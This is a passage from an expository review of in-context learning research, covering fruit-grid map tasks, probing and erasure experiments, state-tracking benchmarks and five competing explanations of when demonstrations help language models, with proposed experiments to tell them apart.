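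The answer is cucumber, but the walk never shows that pear is next to berry. It reaches pear only once, from lemon, and goes straight back, so a solver has to combine several clues. The walk passes through peach, lemon and pear in that order. Peach leads to apple and lemon leads to cherry, so pear should lead to the next cell in the same direction, which is cucumber.

Matsutani and colleagues use "demonstration" to mean a complete solved problem with its own walk, pairs and final answer, from a map with the fruits in other places. They don't count the query's six pairs as demonstrations, so their "zero-shot" prompt already contains six solved moves on the query's map. The demonstrations contain no reasoning steps and no information about where any fruit is on the query's map, but they can show how the walk, the pairs and the answer are related.

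### Maps that models form but do not use

The task builds on work by Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, who gave Llama-3.1-8B random walks over a grid of everyday words and had it predict a valid next word. Each layer of such a model represents a token as a long list of numbers, called its activations. As the walk grew longer, neighbouring words came to have similar activations, and a two-dimensional plot of them looked like the grid. Park and colleagues measured this with the Dirichlet energy:

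E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖², summed over all pairs of neighbouring words i and j

Here hᵢ is the average activation of word i, so the energy is low when neighbours have similar activations. The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy started to rise quickly. Park and colleagues concluded that the model first learns the map and then uses it to predict.

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) offers a simpler explanation. A model can look up what followed the current word earlier in the walk and predict it again, which always gives a valid step. Attention heads, the components that draw information from earlier tokens, do this lookup. Switching off the 32 heads most specialised in the lookup cut accuracy from about 90% to 40%, while switching off 32 random heads left accuracy at about 85%.

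The map-like plot could be a by-product of the way some attention heads mix each word's activations with those of the previous word, which in a walk is always a neighbour. When Arditi took 16 random lists of numbers and added to each the average of its neighbours' lists, the grid appeared in the plot.

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue that models both copy steps and infer the map. They moved activations from a prompt about one map into a prompt about another. This shifted the predictions towards the first map, even for links that the second prompt didn't show. But the first prompt could have shown those links, so the result doesn't rule out copying.

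A model can't move two cells by copying a single step, so Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) used example pairs to introduce the task in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*. Four open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters got about 40% right on a 4-by-4 grid, although their activations reflected the map. Some models scored above 75% when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so these models could infer the move from the pairs. Lepori and colleagues concluded that the maps in the activations were largely "inert".

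Reasoning did not solve the problem either. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 had some success when the words formed a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models did not have this difficulty when the prompt described the grid.

Lepori and colleagues also tried a prompt with three demonstrations, but the results were still poor. All three used the same map as the query, with every word in the same place, whereas Matsutani and colleagues used a new arrangement each time.

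### From 0 to 32 demonstrations

Matsutani and colleagues tested five types of map: square grids of 4 by 4, 5 by 5 and 3 by 5 cells, a 4-by-4 triangular grid, and a 4-by-4 torus, in which opposite edges join. Each type had 300 queries, which stayed the same regardless of the number of demonstrations.

Demonstrations raised the accuracy of three Qwen3 base models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights, on all five types. The gains levelled off as the number of demonstrations grew. Models from the Llama, Gemma and Ministral families showed similar results. Three closed models, which had to answer with little or no reasoning, also benefited substantially. GPT-6.1-Terra passed 80% accuracy with 32 demonstrations, while choosing at random among all the fruits would give 4% to 7%, depending on the grid.

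Demonstrations helped even when they used a different type of grid from the query, so they did more than reveal the shape of the map. But accuracy was much lower when the demonstrations contained only walks or only pairs, or when random fruits replaced the correct targets.

### Guessing by elimination

A model can answer many of these queries without a map. On the 4-by-4 square grid, a move of two cells always starts in the left half and ends in the right half, so no fruit appears in more than one pair. The six pairs and the query use 13 of the 16 fruits, so guessing among the other three would be right 33% of the time.

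The sample prompt is easier still. Its three leftover fruits are plum, cucumber and the fruit in the unvisited cell, which the prompt never mentions. A model that guesses between plum and cucumber would be right half the time.

Lepori and colleagues also included six pairs in their prompts for two-cell moves on this grid, so the models they reported at 40% may have done little better than guessing among the answers left after elimination.

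Each demonstration ends with an answer that none of its pairs has used, so demonstrations can teach the shortcut. To measure the shortcut's effect, Matsutani and colleagues shuffled the query's walk, which destroys the map but keeps the same words. The Qwen3 models did almost as well with the shuffled walk as with the real one. The closed models did clearly better with the real walk, so they must have used the order of the fruits.

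In a second check, the researchers considered only answers among the three leftover fruits. With demonstrations, more than 33% of these were correct. The improvement was modest for Llama-3.2-3B and substantial for larger models. This check is weaker than the shuffled walk because the researchers made sure the right answer always appeared in the walk, while the other leftovers might not, so the fair baseline is somewhat above 33%.

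Matsutani and colleagues acknowledge that much of the gains comes from elimination. The best evidence that demonstrations help with the map itself comes from the closed models. But the researchers could examine activations only in open models, including the Qwen3 models that did nearly as well without a usable walk.

### Reading the map with a probe

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read some property from another model's activations. If it succeeds on new prompts, the activations contain that information. On most grids, the probe used here turned each fruit's activations, a list of 2,560 numbers in Qwen3-4B, into a point on a plane. It then estimated the probability that two fruits are neighbours from the distance d between their points:

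p = σ(β − d²)

The function σ converts any number into a probability, and β is a threshold that the probe learns. If β is 2, for example, fruits one unit apart have a 73% probability of being neighbours, and fruits two units apart have a 12% probability.

Matsutani and colleagues trained the probes on 500 prompts and scored them with the AUC, here the chance that a pair of neighbours ranks above a pair that are not neighbours. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on the 4-by-4 square grid:

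| Layer | No demonstrations | 16 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| 36 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

The map was about as easy to read with demonstrations as without them, and if anything slightly harder, so the better answers did not come from a clearer map. The scores are well above the 0.5 expected from guessing but far from perfect. The dispute over copying can't be settled from these scores, because a probe that predicts only which fruits are neighbours could succeed using only the mixing that Arditi describes.

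Demonstrations changed where in the activations the probe found the map. In layer 36, a probe trained on prompts without demonstrations scored 0.66 on prompts with 16 demonstrations, while a probe trained on prompts with 16 scored 0.74. The two probes' directions had an overlap of only 0.19, where 1 means identical. The overlap between the probes for 16 and 32 demonstrations was 0.88. Matsutani and colleagues suggest that demonstrations move the map to a place where later processing can use it. The shift alone doesn't show this, since any long text before the query might also change the activations.

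### Erasing the map

A probe can find information that the model itself never uses. To test for use, researchers intervene, which means that they change the activations and check whether the answers change. Matsutani and colleagues erased the map with this operation:

h ← h − Π(h − h̄)

Here h is a fruit's activations, h̄ is the average over all the fruits in the walk, and Π keeps only the part along the directions the probe reads. After the operation, all the fruits have the same value along those directions. The researchers then trained a new probe and erased again, 20 times in all. Because any damage to the activations could lower accuracy, they also erased equally large parts along random directions.

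The table shows how much each kind of erasure lowered the log probability of the correct answer on the 4-by-4 square grid. A value of 0.1 means the probability fell by about 10%.

| Model | Map erased, no demonstrations | Random part erased, no demonstrations | Map erased, 16 demonstrations | Random part erased, 16 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.117 | 0.221 | 0.106 | 0.052 |
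| Qwen3-8B | 0.129 | 0.124 | 0.050 | 0.023 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.023 | 0.102 | 0.026 | 0.039 |

Matsutani and colleagues conclude that models rely more on the map when given demonstrations. In all 15 combinations of model and grid, erasing the map did more harm, relative to random erasure, with 16 demonstrations than with none. The difference was statistically significant in 12.

The absolute figures support this conclusion less clearly. With demonstrations, the harm from erasing the map rose in eight combinations and fell in seven, while the harm from random erasure fell in all 15. Much of the relative increase therefore reflects greater resistance to random damage. The best support comes from Qwen3-14B, where erasing the map did more harm with demonstrations on all five grids, though the difference was very small on the grid in the table.

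The erasure was also incomplete. After 20 rounds, a new probe in layer 20 of Qwen3-4B still scored about 0.7, so the experiment may underestimate how much the models use the map.

Two further measurements fit the researchers' account. Lepori and colleagues had found that the map was fainter in the six pairs than in the walk, but with more demonstrations, the activations of the fruits in the pairs matched the map more closely. The models also directed more attention to the walk and less to the pairs when they produced the answer.

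### Puzzles, websites and Othello

Matsutani and colleagues also tried demonstrations from different "worlds" on more practical tasks, using Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 models. Scores rose with the number of demonstrations on every task, but there are simpler explanations for this than better use of hidden structure.

In the ARC-AGI puzzles, each demonstration was a whole puzzle with a different rule from the query's. The models rarely produced a fully correct grid, so the researchers scored the share of correct cells. By this measure, copying the input grid unchanged scores 51% on ARC-AGI-1 and 57% on ARC-AGI-2, so a model could raise its score a good deal by learning to return a grid of the right size that resembles the input.

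The web tasks came from Mind2Web, where a model reads a page's code and chooses the next action, such as clicking a button. The demonstrations showed other websites. A model could learn from them how to use a page's structure, or just how to write its choice in the required form.

In the Othello task, the model read 8 to 52 moves and had to name a legal next move, without being told which game it was. Tracking the pieces is a global procedure, because a single move can flip pieces in several directions. A random choice is legal 16% of the time among all 64 squares and 41% of the time among the empty squares. But a model that learned from the demonstrations never to repeat a square could gain those 25 percentage points without tracking any pieces. The researchers did not repeat the erasure experiment on these tasks, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from hidden structure.

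### Boxes and keys

Demonstrations helped much less in a task where the situation changes at every step than in one with a fruit map, which stays the same while the model reads about it. Yang describes the experiment in the second chapter of a doctoral dissertation, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026). Yang and Ettinger first published the results in *Can You Follow Me?* in October 2023, and they tested the ChatGPT of that time.

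The game has ten boxes and ten keys. At each step, a player opens one box and takes one key. The model must list whether each box is open and whether the player has each key, which makes 20 facts in total. The demonstrations are the first steps of the same game, each followed by a correct list. Further steps follow without lists, and the model has to give the list after the last one. In one version, random strings replace the ordinary words for boxes, keys and actions.

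| Demonstrations | Facts correct, ordinary words | Whole list correct, ordinary words | Facts correct, random strings | Whole list correct, random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% | 22% | 92% | 19% |
| 3 | 93% | 34% | 93% | 22% |
| 5 | 95% | 36% | 96% | 52% |

ChatGPT got most individual facts right but rarely the whole list. These results are consistent, since a model that gets each of 20 facts right 92% of the time, independently, would get all 20 right only 19% of the time.

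The improvement with more demonstrations is partly due to the experiment's design. Games lasted at most ten steps, so a prompt with two demonstrations left one to eight steps to track, while a prompt with five left only one to five. When the instructions reversed the usual meaning of "true" and "false", extra demonstrations brought no consistent gain, and ChatGPT never got more than 20% of the lists right.

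A follow-up required the list after every step. With two demonstrations, the share of correct lists fell from 60% to 40% by step 3, but with five it was still 60% at step 6. Yang concludes that more demonstrations help "only temporarily or over a limited number of steps".

The number of steps mattered more than the complexity of the situation. With two demonstrations and ordinary words, the share of correct lists rose from 22% to 46% when the game started from a later position, with some boxes already open and fewer steps to follow. As the games went on, errors increased mainly among facts that the latest step hadn't affected. ChatGPT either repeated an earlier mistake or changed a fact that had been correct.

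These results are compatible with those of Matsutani and colleagues, because the two tasks make different demands. In the fruit task, a model can return to the walk at any time and the move is always two cells long, so an early misreading need not affect anything else. In the box game, a model that relies on its last list carries every mistake forward, as in deeply nested code. *LEAPS* (2026) reports a similar difference in newer models. As inputs grew longer, state tracking declined steadily, while pattern learning improved at first because strong models could use the extra data.

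Later models soon outperformed the 2023 ChatGPT on short sequences. In *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025) gave models one solved example and a story in which three people in a line repeatedly swap places, and asked whether one person stood to the left or the right of another. GPT-3.5 was right 95% of the time before any swap, but only 54% after one swap and 48% after two, which is no better than guessing. GPT-4o stayed between 96% and 100% from the first swap to the tenth.

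Longer sequences of updates remain hard, especially without written steps. *WMIP* (2026) tested 18 models with almost no room to write anything but the answer, and accuracy fell as the number of updates grew. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) reports that even frontier reasoning models have trouble with long sequences of the harder kinds of update.

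A model's record of its own work can greatly affect how well it tracks state. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss on MD5, a standard procedure that reduces any file to a short code. The task took 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier ones. The model succeeded when its earlier reasoning remained in its context and usually failed when the experimenters removed it. When they moved the same text from the model's reasoning channel to its visible replies, it still usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls.

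## Explanations tested against the seven cases

Demonstrations helped a great deal in long addition, made no clear difference in RoboGrid and lowered accuracy in competition mathematics. Five explanations could account for parts of this pattern:

- Selection: demonstrations tell a model which of its existing skills to use.
- Shortcut: a few examples fit many procedures, and the model settles on one that is too simple or too local.
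- Execution: the model has the right procedure but can't carry it through.
- Distraction: demonstrations lead the model astray or crowd the prompt.
- Redundancy: the instructions or the model's training already supply what the demonstrations show.

### Selection

If a prompt contains "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". The two examples can't have taught it where Curie came from. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, argue that they told the model what kind of text it was reading. To predict the next word of a biography, a model has to work out that it is reading a biography, and it can use the same ability on a list of examples. Xie and colleagues call the hidden kind of text a concept, and write the model's prediction as an average over concepts:

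p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

Each example changes the weights in this average. If each example is twice as probable under the right concept as under a rival, ten examples multiply the odds in favor of the right concept by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000.

Xie and colleagues prove that this process leads to the best possible predictions as the number of examples grows, in a simplified setting where each concept is a random process that generates documents. The proof assumes that the right concept is among those behind the training text, and that each example reveals more about the concept than the unnatural transitions between examples obscure. The transitions are unnatural because a real biography, for instance, rarely jumps from a nationality to another person's name.

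Small transformers trained on documents from five concepts became more accurate with more examples of those concepts, but in-context learning failed on five new ones. If large models work the same way, demonstrations can't supply a skill that training left out. But training on only five concepts does little to push a network to learn anything more general, so the result may not apply to large models.

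The mix of training tasks seems to matter for this. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2026) proves that training on more extreme tasks makes it easier to identify an unusual task from a prompt, but harms generalisation when training data are scarce. The experiments used numerical sequences, so the size of either effect in language models is unclear.

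In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023), Pan, Gao and colleagues tried to separate recognising a task from learning one, using 16 classification datasets and three model families with up to 175 billion parameters. In one condition, the demonstrations had random labels, so a model could only recognise the task. In another, arbitrary symbols such as numbers replaced the labels and the prompt gave no instructions, so the model had to learn what each symbol meant from the examples.

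With random labels, accuracy was above chance but hardly changed with more demonstrations or larger models. With arbitrary symbols as labels, large models improved as demonstrations were added, but small models did not. At 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with symbols as with the real labels. Min and colleagues' finding that random labels have little effect therefore doesn't hold for large models with many demonstrations.

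However, the large models learned a local rule here. A model could still judge from its training whether a film review was favourable, and needed the examples only to find the symbol for "favourable". Pan and colleagues themselves say that this might be an advanced form of recognition. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) report in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that the two abilities also compete during training, and that stronger competition is associated with worse in-context learning.

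If demonstrations only select a skill, wrong content should do little harm as long as it still points to the right skill. Gains should also level off once the task is clear. Word problems fit both predictions. Greek letters and false equations hardly lowered accuracy, and eight answer-only demonstrations did no better than two. The fruit maps partly fit, because demonstrations from other maps can only show what to do with the query's map, not where any fruit is on it.

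Long addition fits the selection explanation worst. The training data surely included addition, and demonstrations with a false equation in every step still look like addition, yet they brought accuracy down to nearly zero. Selection can still explain this result if the selected skills are very small, such as adding two digits or copying a list, and the demonstration shows how to combine them. Xie and colleagues suggest that models might handle some unseen concepts in roughly this way. But then the demonstration supplies the procedure, so selection is no longer an alternative to learning.

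### Shortcut

Suppose a learner must recognise strings that consist of some zeros followed by the same number of ones. Among all strings of up to four digits, only 01 and 0011 qualify. A learner who has seen all of these strings could count the zeros and ones or memorise the two strings that qualify. Memorising may well be simpler, but it fails on 000111.

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain why a preference for simple rules can backfire. A learner that always picks the rule with the shortest description will do well on inputs like those it has seen, but that rule may give wrong answers on other inputs.

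Yang and colleagues trained two small transformers to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions with answers from 0 to 9. One read each written-out solution as a single text. The other solved every subproblem in a separate context and passed back only the answer. Both were almost perfect on solutions of up to 595 tokens, the longest in training. On solutions 1.5 to 2 times that long, the model that read the whole text scored 14.2%, close to guessing, while the other scored 99.6%. They also prove that a transformer reading the whole text can represent the recursive rule with little overhead, so the first model's design did not rule out the right procedure.

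In that comparison, the first model also had to read much longer texts than it had trained on, while most of the separate contexts stayed short. A second experiment gives more direct evidence of a shortcut. During training, the final answer always matched a value that appeared deep inside the written solution. When the researchers broke this link, the model that read the whole text gave that value in 92.7% of cases and the right answer in 7.0%. The model with separate contexts, which couldn't see the value, was right 87.3% of the time. Five other planted shortcuts had similar effects. These results show that a transformer will use such a shortcut, but not how often ordinary prompts contain one.

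*Case-Based or Rule-Based* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar preference in pretrained models fine-tuned to add numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-2 answered every test sum correctly when the test sums were a random sample. The researchers then removed every sum in which both numbers lay between 40 and 60 from the training data. More than 95% of the sums remained, but accuracy collapsed in the middle of the missing region, where the model had no similar sums to learn from.

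Written steps changed which sums the models got wrong but did not eliminate the errors. With them, GPT-2 could solve 42 + 43 but not 47 + 48. The second sum requires adding 4, 4 and a carried 1, a combination that no training sum contained. The model had learned many particular column sums, but not a general rule for adding a carry. Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 had similar gaps.

Stating the rule helped models add long numbers. Hu and colleagues put a program for addition into the input and trained GPT-3.5 to quote the relevant line before each step. After training on 100 sums of up to five digits, the model got more than 95% of 12-digit sums right. Code-davinci-002 had also added long numbers well when the prompt spelled out the carry rule, but badly when the prompt used a scratchpad without it.

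Most of this evidence comes from training. A prompted model has far fewer examples but much more prior knowledge, so it may favour different rules. However, Hu and colleagues report that models also rely on similar cases when learning from a prompt, and have trouble extracting rules from the examples.

If shortcuts are the problem, wrong answers should follow a recognisable simpler rule, and examples that exclude that rule should help. The pointer-following task fits this explanation quite well. On PEN, o1-preview failed with answer-only examples but usually succeeded once the prompt also described the procedure and asked it to reason. The fruit maps also allow a shortcut, because a model can improve by learning to pick a fruit that has not yet appeared in a pair.

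F-ICL limits how widely this explanation applies. Its ideal predictor favours short programs, yet only 2.8% of the models' wrong answers matched that predictor's output. The models often repeated an earlier output instead, so any shortcut they took was rarely the simplest program that fitted the examples. In RoboGrid, the prompt gave the full grammar, so a shallow example should not have left the rules for nesting ambiguous.

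### Execution

A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) use this to prove a limit on what a model can compute before it writes anything. They show that a constant-depth threshold circuit can do the same computation. Its gates check whether at least, or at most, a given number of their inputs are 1. A longer input may need many more gates, but the longest chain from input to output stays the same length. The proof assumes that the network's numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the input length.

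Most complexity theorists believe that these circuits can't solve every problem that an ordinary algorithm solves in polynomial time. If they are right, no transformer of this kind can take any context-free grammar and string as input and always decide whether the grammar generates the string without intermediate steps. RELIC tests models on this kind of decision.

The theorem concerns inputs that grow without limit, so it doesn't show that ten nested blocks are too many. It also doesn't explain failures on parity, which these circuits can compute by counting. Merrill and Sabharwal construct a transformer that carries out any constant-depth threshold circuit described in its prompt. A prompt can therefore, in principle, convey a whole procedure if the procedure is shallow enough.

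The limit no longer applies once a model reads its own output. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), the gain depends on how many steps the model writes. If the number of steps grows only logarithmically with input length, the gain is small. If it grows linearly, a slightly modified transformer can recognise every regular language. With polynomially many steps, it can solve exactly the problems that have polynomial-time algorithms, including recognition for any context-free grammar. These theorems prove only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

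The nested-call experiment in *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* tests how far models get without written steps. A similar question, with invented functions, would ask for the value of `drum(5)`:

```
def pond(x): return x + 3
def kite(x): return pond(x) + 1
def drum(x): return kite(x) + 2
```

The answer is 5 + 3 + 1 + 2 = 11. Every function adds 1, 2 or 3, and comment lines keep all the prompts equally long. Four worked examples preceded every question, and the model could reply with at most eight tokens. The accuracy of the eleven models fell from 88–100% with one function to at most 52% with four and 15% with eight.

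With eight functions, even the best model did no better than a fixed guess. If the functions add 1, 2 and 3 equally often, always adding 16 to the starting number would give the right answer about 17% of the time. Listing the functions in the order of the calls changed a model's accuracy by at most 9 points on average, so finding that order was not the main difficulty. When asked for one function at a time, Mistral-Small-24B solved 70% of the chains with 24 functions.

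The worked examples clearly did not remove the limit. They may have raised it a little, but the paper reports no run without them.

A companion experiment suggests that the limit depends more on training than on the number of layers. The researchers trained small networks with 2 to 12 layers on nested plans of equal length. When the training plans were at most two levels deep, the networks could solve plans two levels deep at least half the time. When the training plans were up to eight levels deep, the networks managed 9 to 12 levels. The number of layers made no systematic difference. This result fits the shortcut explanation at least as well, because a network that learns a method only for familiar depths would behave the same way.

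Depth can cause errors even when length doesn't. In *Unraveling Syntax*, Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2026) trained a small transformer on nested brackets and tested it on increasingly long inputs. Its error stayed low when the extra brackets were side by side but grew when they were nested. Li and colleagues did not separate depth from length in RoboGrid. Schulz and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1 Instant on long arithmetic expressions. It was right in five of five attempts on flat expressions and two of five on deeply nested ones, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in six. GPT-5.1 Thinking solved all of them.

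If execution is the problem, demonstrations should help mainly by getting a model to write smaller or clearer steps. Long addition fits this prediction well, because the explicit prompt made the model write out every column sum and carry. PERM also fits well, because numbering the words helped GPT-4.

RoboGrid fits this explanation only in a broader sense. Its models could reason in writing, so the limit on a single answer doesn't apply directly. They more likely lost their place in a long record. PEN fits badly, since GPT-4 got most of its steps wrong even with worked examples. Errors that frequent suggest it had not grasped the procedure. String classification also shows that execution is not always the limiting factor. Models that could output only a few tokens still improved with more examples, and format explained only part of the gain.

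### Distraction

A demonstration can do harm if the model copies from it, if it makes the prompt too long, or if it suggests a task other than the one in the query. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) studied the last of these. They trained small transformers to predict the output of a function from examples. Each training prompt used a single linear or quadratic function. Each test prompt contained up to 20 examples of a linear function, then up to 20 examples of a quadratic function and a quadratic query.

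More linear examples made the quadratic predictions worse. More quadratic examples reduced the error again, but each one helped less than the one before. Switching from quadratic to linear had the same effect. Models trained on the two kinds of function in random order recovered least. The one exception was that a few linear examples could reduce the error when there were very few quadratic ones.

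This interference may not be a flaw in how the models learn. In training, all the examples in a prompt came from the same function, so using all of them was reasonable. A careful statistician making the same assumption would also be misled by an unannounced switch. Rød and colleagues caution against applying their numbers to large language models, but they describe an earlier experiment with Vicuna-13B, a chat model. It answered every question about a short story correctly when given one story at a time, but only about 75% when the prompt had grown to eight stories.

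In one version of the simulation by Xie and colleagues, accuracy was lower with a few examples than with none, then recovered as more were added. They suspect that the unfamiliar layout of a prompt with examples disrupted the model's predictions at first. On this view, distraction is an early stage of selection, when the examples don't yet provide enough evidence to outweigh the effect of the layout.

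Extra text does not always harm performance. Schulz and colleagues put other bracket strings, including an ungrammatical one, before their nested inputs, and the errors hardly changed.

The best evidence for distraction comes from competition mathematics, where worked solutions lowered the accuracy of reasoning models and one model applied a restriction from the demonstration to the wrong problem. The F-ICL results also fit this explanation, because most wrong answers after eight examples repeated an earlier output.

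The fruit maps are the clearest counterexample to the interference explanation. Every demonstration placed the fruits differently from the query's map, so 32 demonstrations should have interfered a great deal, but accuracy rose. Very long demonstrations also helped in long addition.

Demonstrations can also distract a model without changing its score. On GSM8K, they introduced about as many errors in Llama 3.1 8B's answers as they corrected. Li and colleagues report only total scores for RoboGrid, so the flat scores there could also reflect new errors offsetting corrections.

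### Redundancy

If an instruction has already made the right procedure 99% probable, removing the remaining uncertainty can raise accuracy by only about one percentage point. Demonstrations should therefore help most when the task is unfamiliar and the rest of the prompt gives little guidance. Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern with written rules. Models could follow detailed rules in a prompt well enough to make some progress on unfamiliar tasks, but the rules gave no advantage on familiar ones.

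The string classification results support this explanation best. GPT-4o gained far more from correctly labelled examples when the prompt didn't state the rule than when it did. The word-problem results also fit, since older and smaller models gained from worked solutions while most newer ones did not. Gemini tended to put all the blocks on the table and rebuild from there, which suggests that it didn't need a demonstration either.

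RoboGrid included the complete grammar, so the demonstrations were redundant as a source of rules. This can explain why the demonstrations did not help, but not why so few of MiMo-V2-Flash's programs had the right structure without them.

A model can also fail to use information that its prompt contains. One model wrote `DO` in its program although the grammar gave the actual token. A demonstration might have prevented that mistake without adding a new rule. On PEN and PERM, o1-preview already had a full description of the procedure, but worked examples still raised its scores. Similarly, solved sums with every step written out helped code-davinci-002 with long addition far more than a general explanation did.

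### The explanations side by side

| Explanation | What it predicts | Cases that fit | Cases that fit poorly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Early gains that level off; little harm from wrong content; no help if the skill is missing | Word problems; fruit maps in part | Long addition, where false equations in every step ruined accuracy |
| Shortcut | Errors that follow a simpler rule; gains from examples that exclude it | Pointer-following with answer-only examples; the carry rule in addition; guessing by elimination in the fruit maps | F-ICL, where few errors matched the simplest program; RoboGrid, where the prompt stated the grammar |
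| Execution | Falling accuracy as steps are added; gains from smaller written steps | Long addition; PERM; RoboGrid if lost records count | PEN, where most single steps were wrong; string classification, where examples helped without written steps |
| Distraction | Losses from demonstrations; errors that reuse their content | Competition mathematics; copied outputs in F-ICL | Fruit maps; long addition |
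| Redundancy | No gain when the rule is stated or familiar | Newer models on word problems; strings with a stated rule; RoboGrid's flat few-shot scores | o1-preview on PEN and PERM, where worked examples helped despite a full description |

### Telling them apart

Several of these explanations can apply to the same prompt. Selection and redundancy describe different stages of the same process: examples help a model identify the task until the task is clear, and then stop helping. A plausible explanation of RoboGrid combines redundancy and execution: the grammar gives the model the rules, but the model loses track of its place among the blocks. Distraction can reduce the gain from any useful demonstration.

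The shortcut and redundancy explanations are harder to combine, because if the model has understood a prompt that settles which procedure to use, the examples can't leave that choice open. The shortcut and execution explanations are compatible, but both predict failure on long or deep inputs, so accuracy alone can't distinguish them.

The next table gives one experiment for each pair.

| Pair | Experiment | How to read the result |
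|---|---|---|
| Selection, shortcut | Demonstrate an unfamiliar rule, such as carrying at 8, with enough examples to exclude simpler rules | Success favours shortcut; failure favours selection |
| Selection, execution | Ask for each step of the query separately | Recovery favours execution; continued failure suggests a missing skill |
| Selection, distraction | Replace the demonstrations with a line that names the task and format | Equal accuracy favours selection; higher accuracy favours distraction |
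| Selection, redundancy | Add demonstrations to prompts with and without instructions | A gain in both favours selection; a gain only without instructions favours redundancy |
| Shortcut, execution | Vary the depth of the demonstrations and keep the query's depth fixed | A gain from deeper demonstrations favours shortcut; no change favours execution |
| Shortcut, distraction | Swap the demonstrations for equally long ones that exclude the simpler rule | A gain favours shortcut; no change favours distraction |
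| Shortcut, redundancy | Use queries on which the simpler rule and the right rule disagree | Answers that follow the simpler rule favour shortcut; correct answers without demonstrations favour redundancy |
| Execution, distraction | Remove the demonstrations and keep the query | Recovery favours distraction; the same failure favours execution |
| Execution, redundancy | Delete a grammar rule that the demonstrations illustrate | If demonstrations now help, they had been redundant; if not, execution is the likelier limit |
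| Distraction, redundancy | Compare errors query by query, with a reworded prompt as a control | More new errors than rewording causes favour distraction; otherwise redundancy is likelier |

The nested-call experiment was already a test for selection and execution. Eight models recovered when they had to evaluate only one function at a time, which points to execution. The three OLMo-2 models did not recover: they got 43% to 72% of the two-function chains right in a single answer and at most 59% when they evaluated the functions one at a time, so even their single steps were unreliable.

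RoboGrid would suit the test for shortcut and execution because its generator controls nesting depth. The queries could stay at depth 10 while the demonstrations were 1, 5 or 10 levels deep. Shallow demonstrations would need extra commands to match the length of the deep ones, and all demonstrations would have to use the query's vocabulary. Any written reasoning should follow the same layout at every depth, since a better layout could make the steps easier to execute.

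Such a test would need far more than the 200 programs per condition that Li and colleagues used. It would need about 1,100 per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 21.5% to 26.5% in the share of programs that parse. Fewer would be enough if every condition used the same queries and the analysis compared the conditions query by query.
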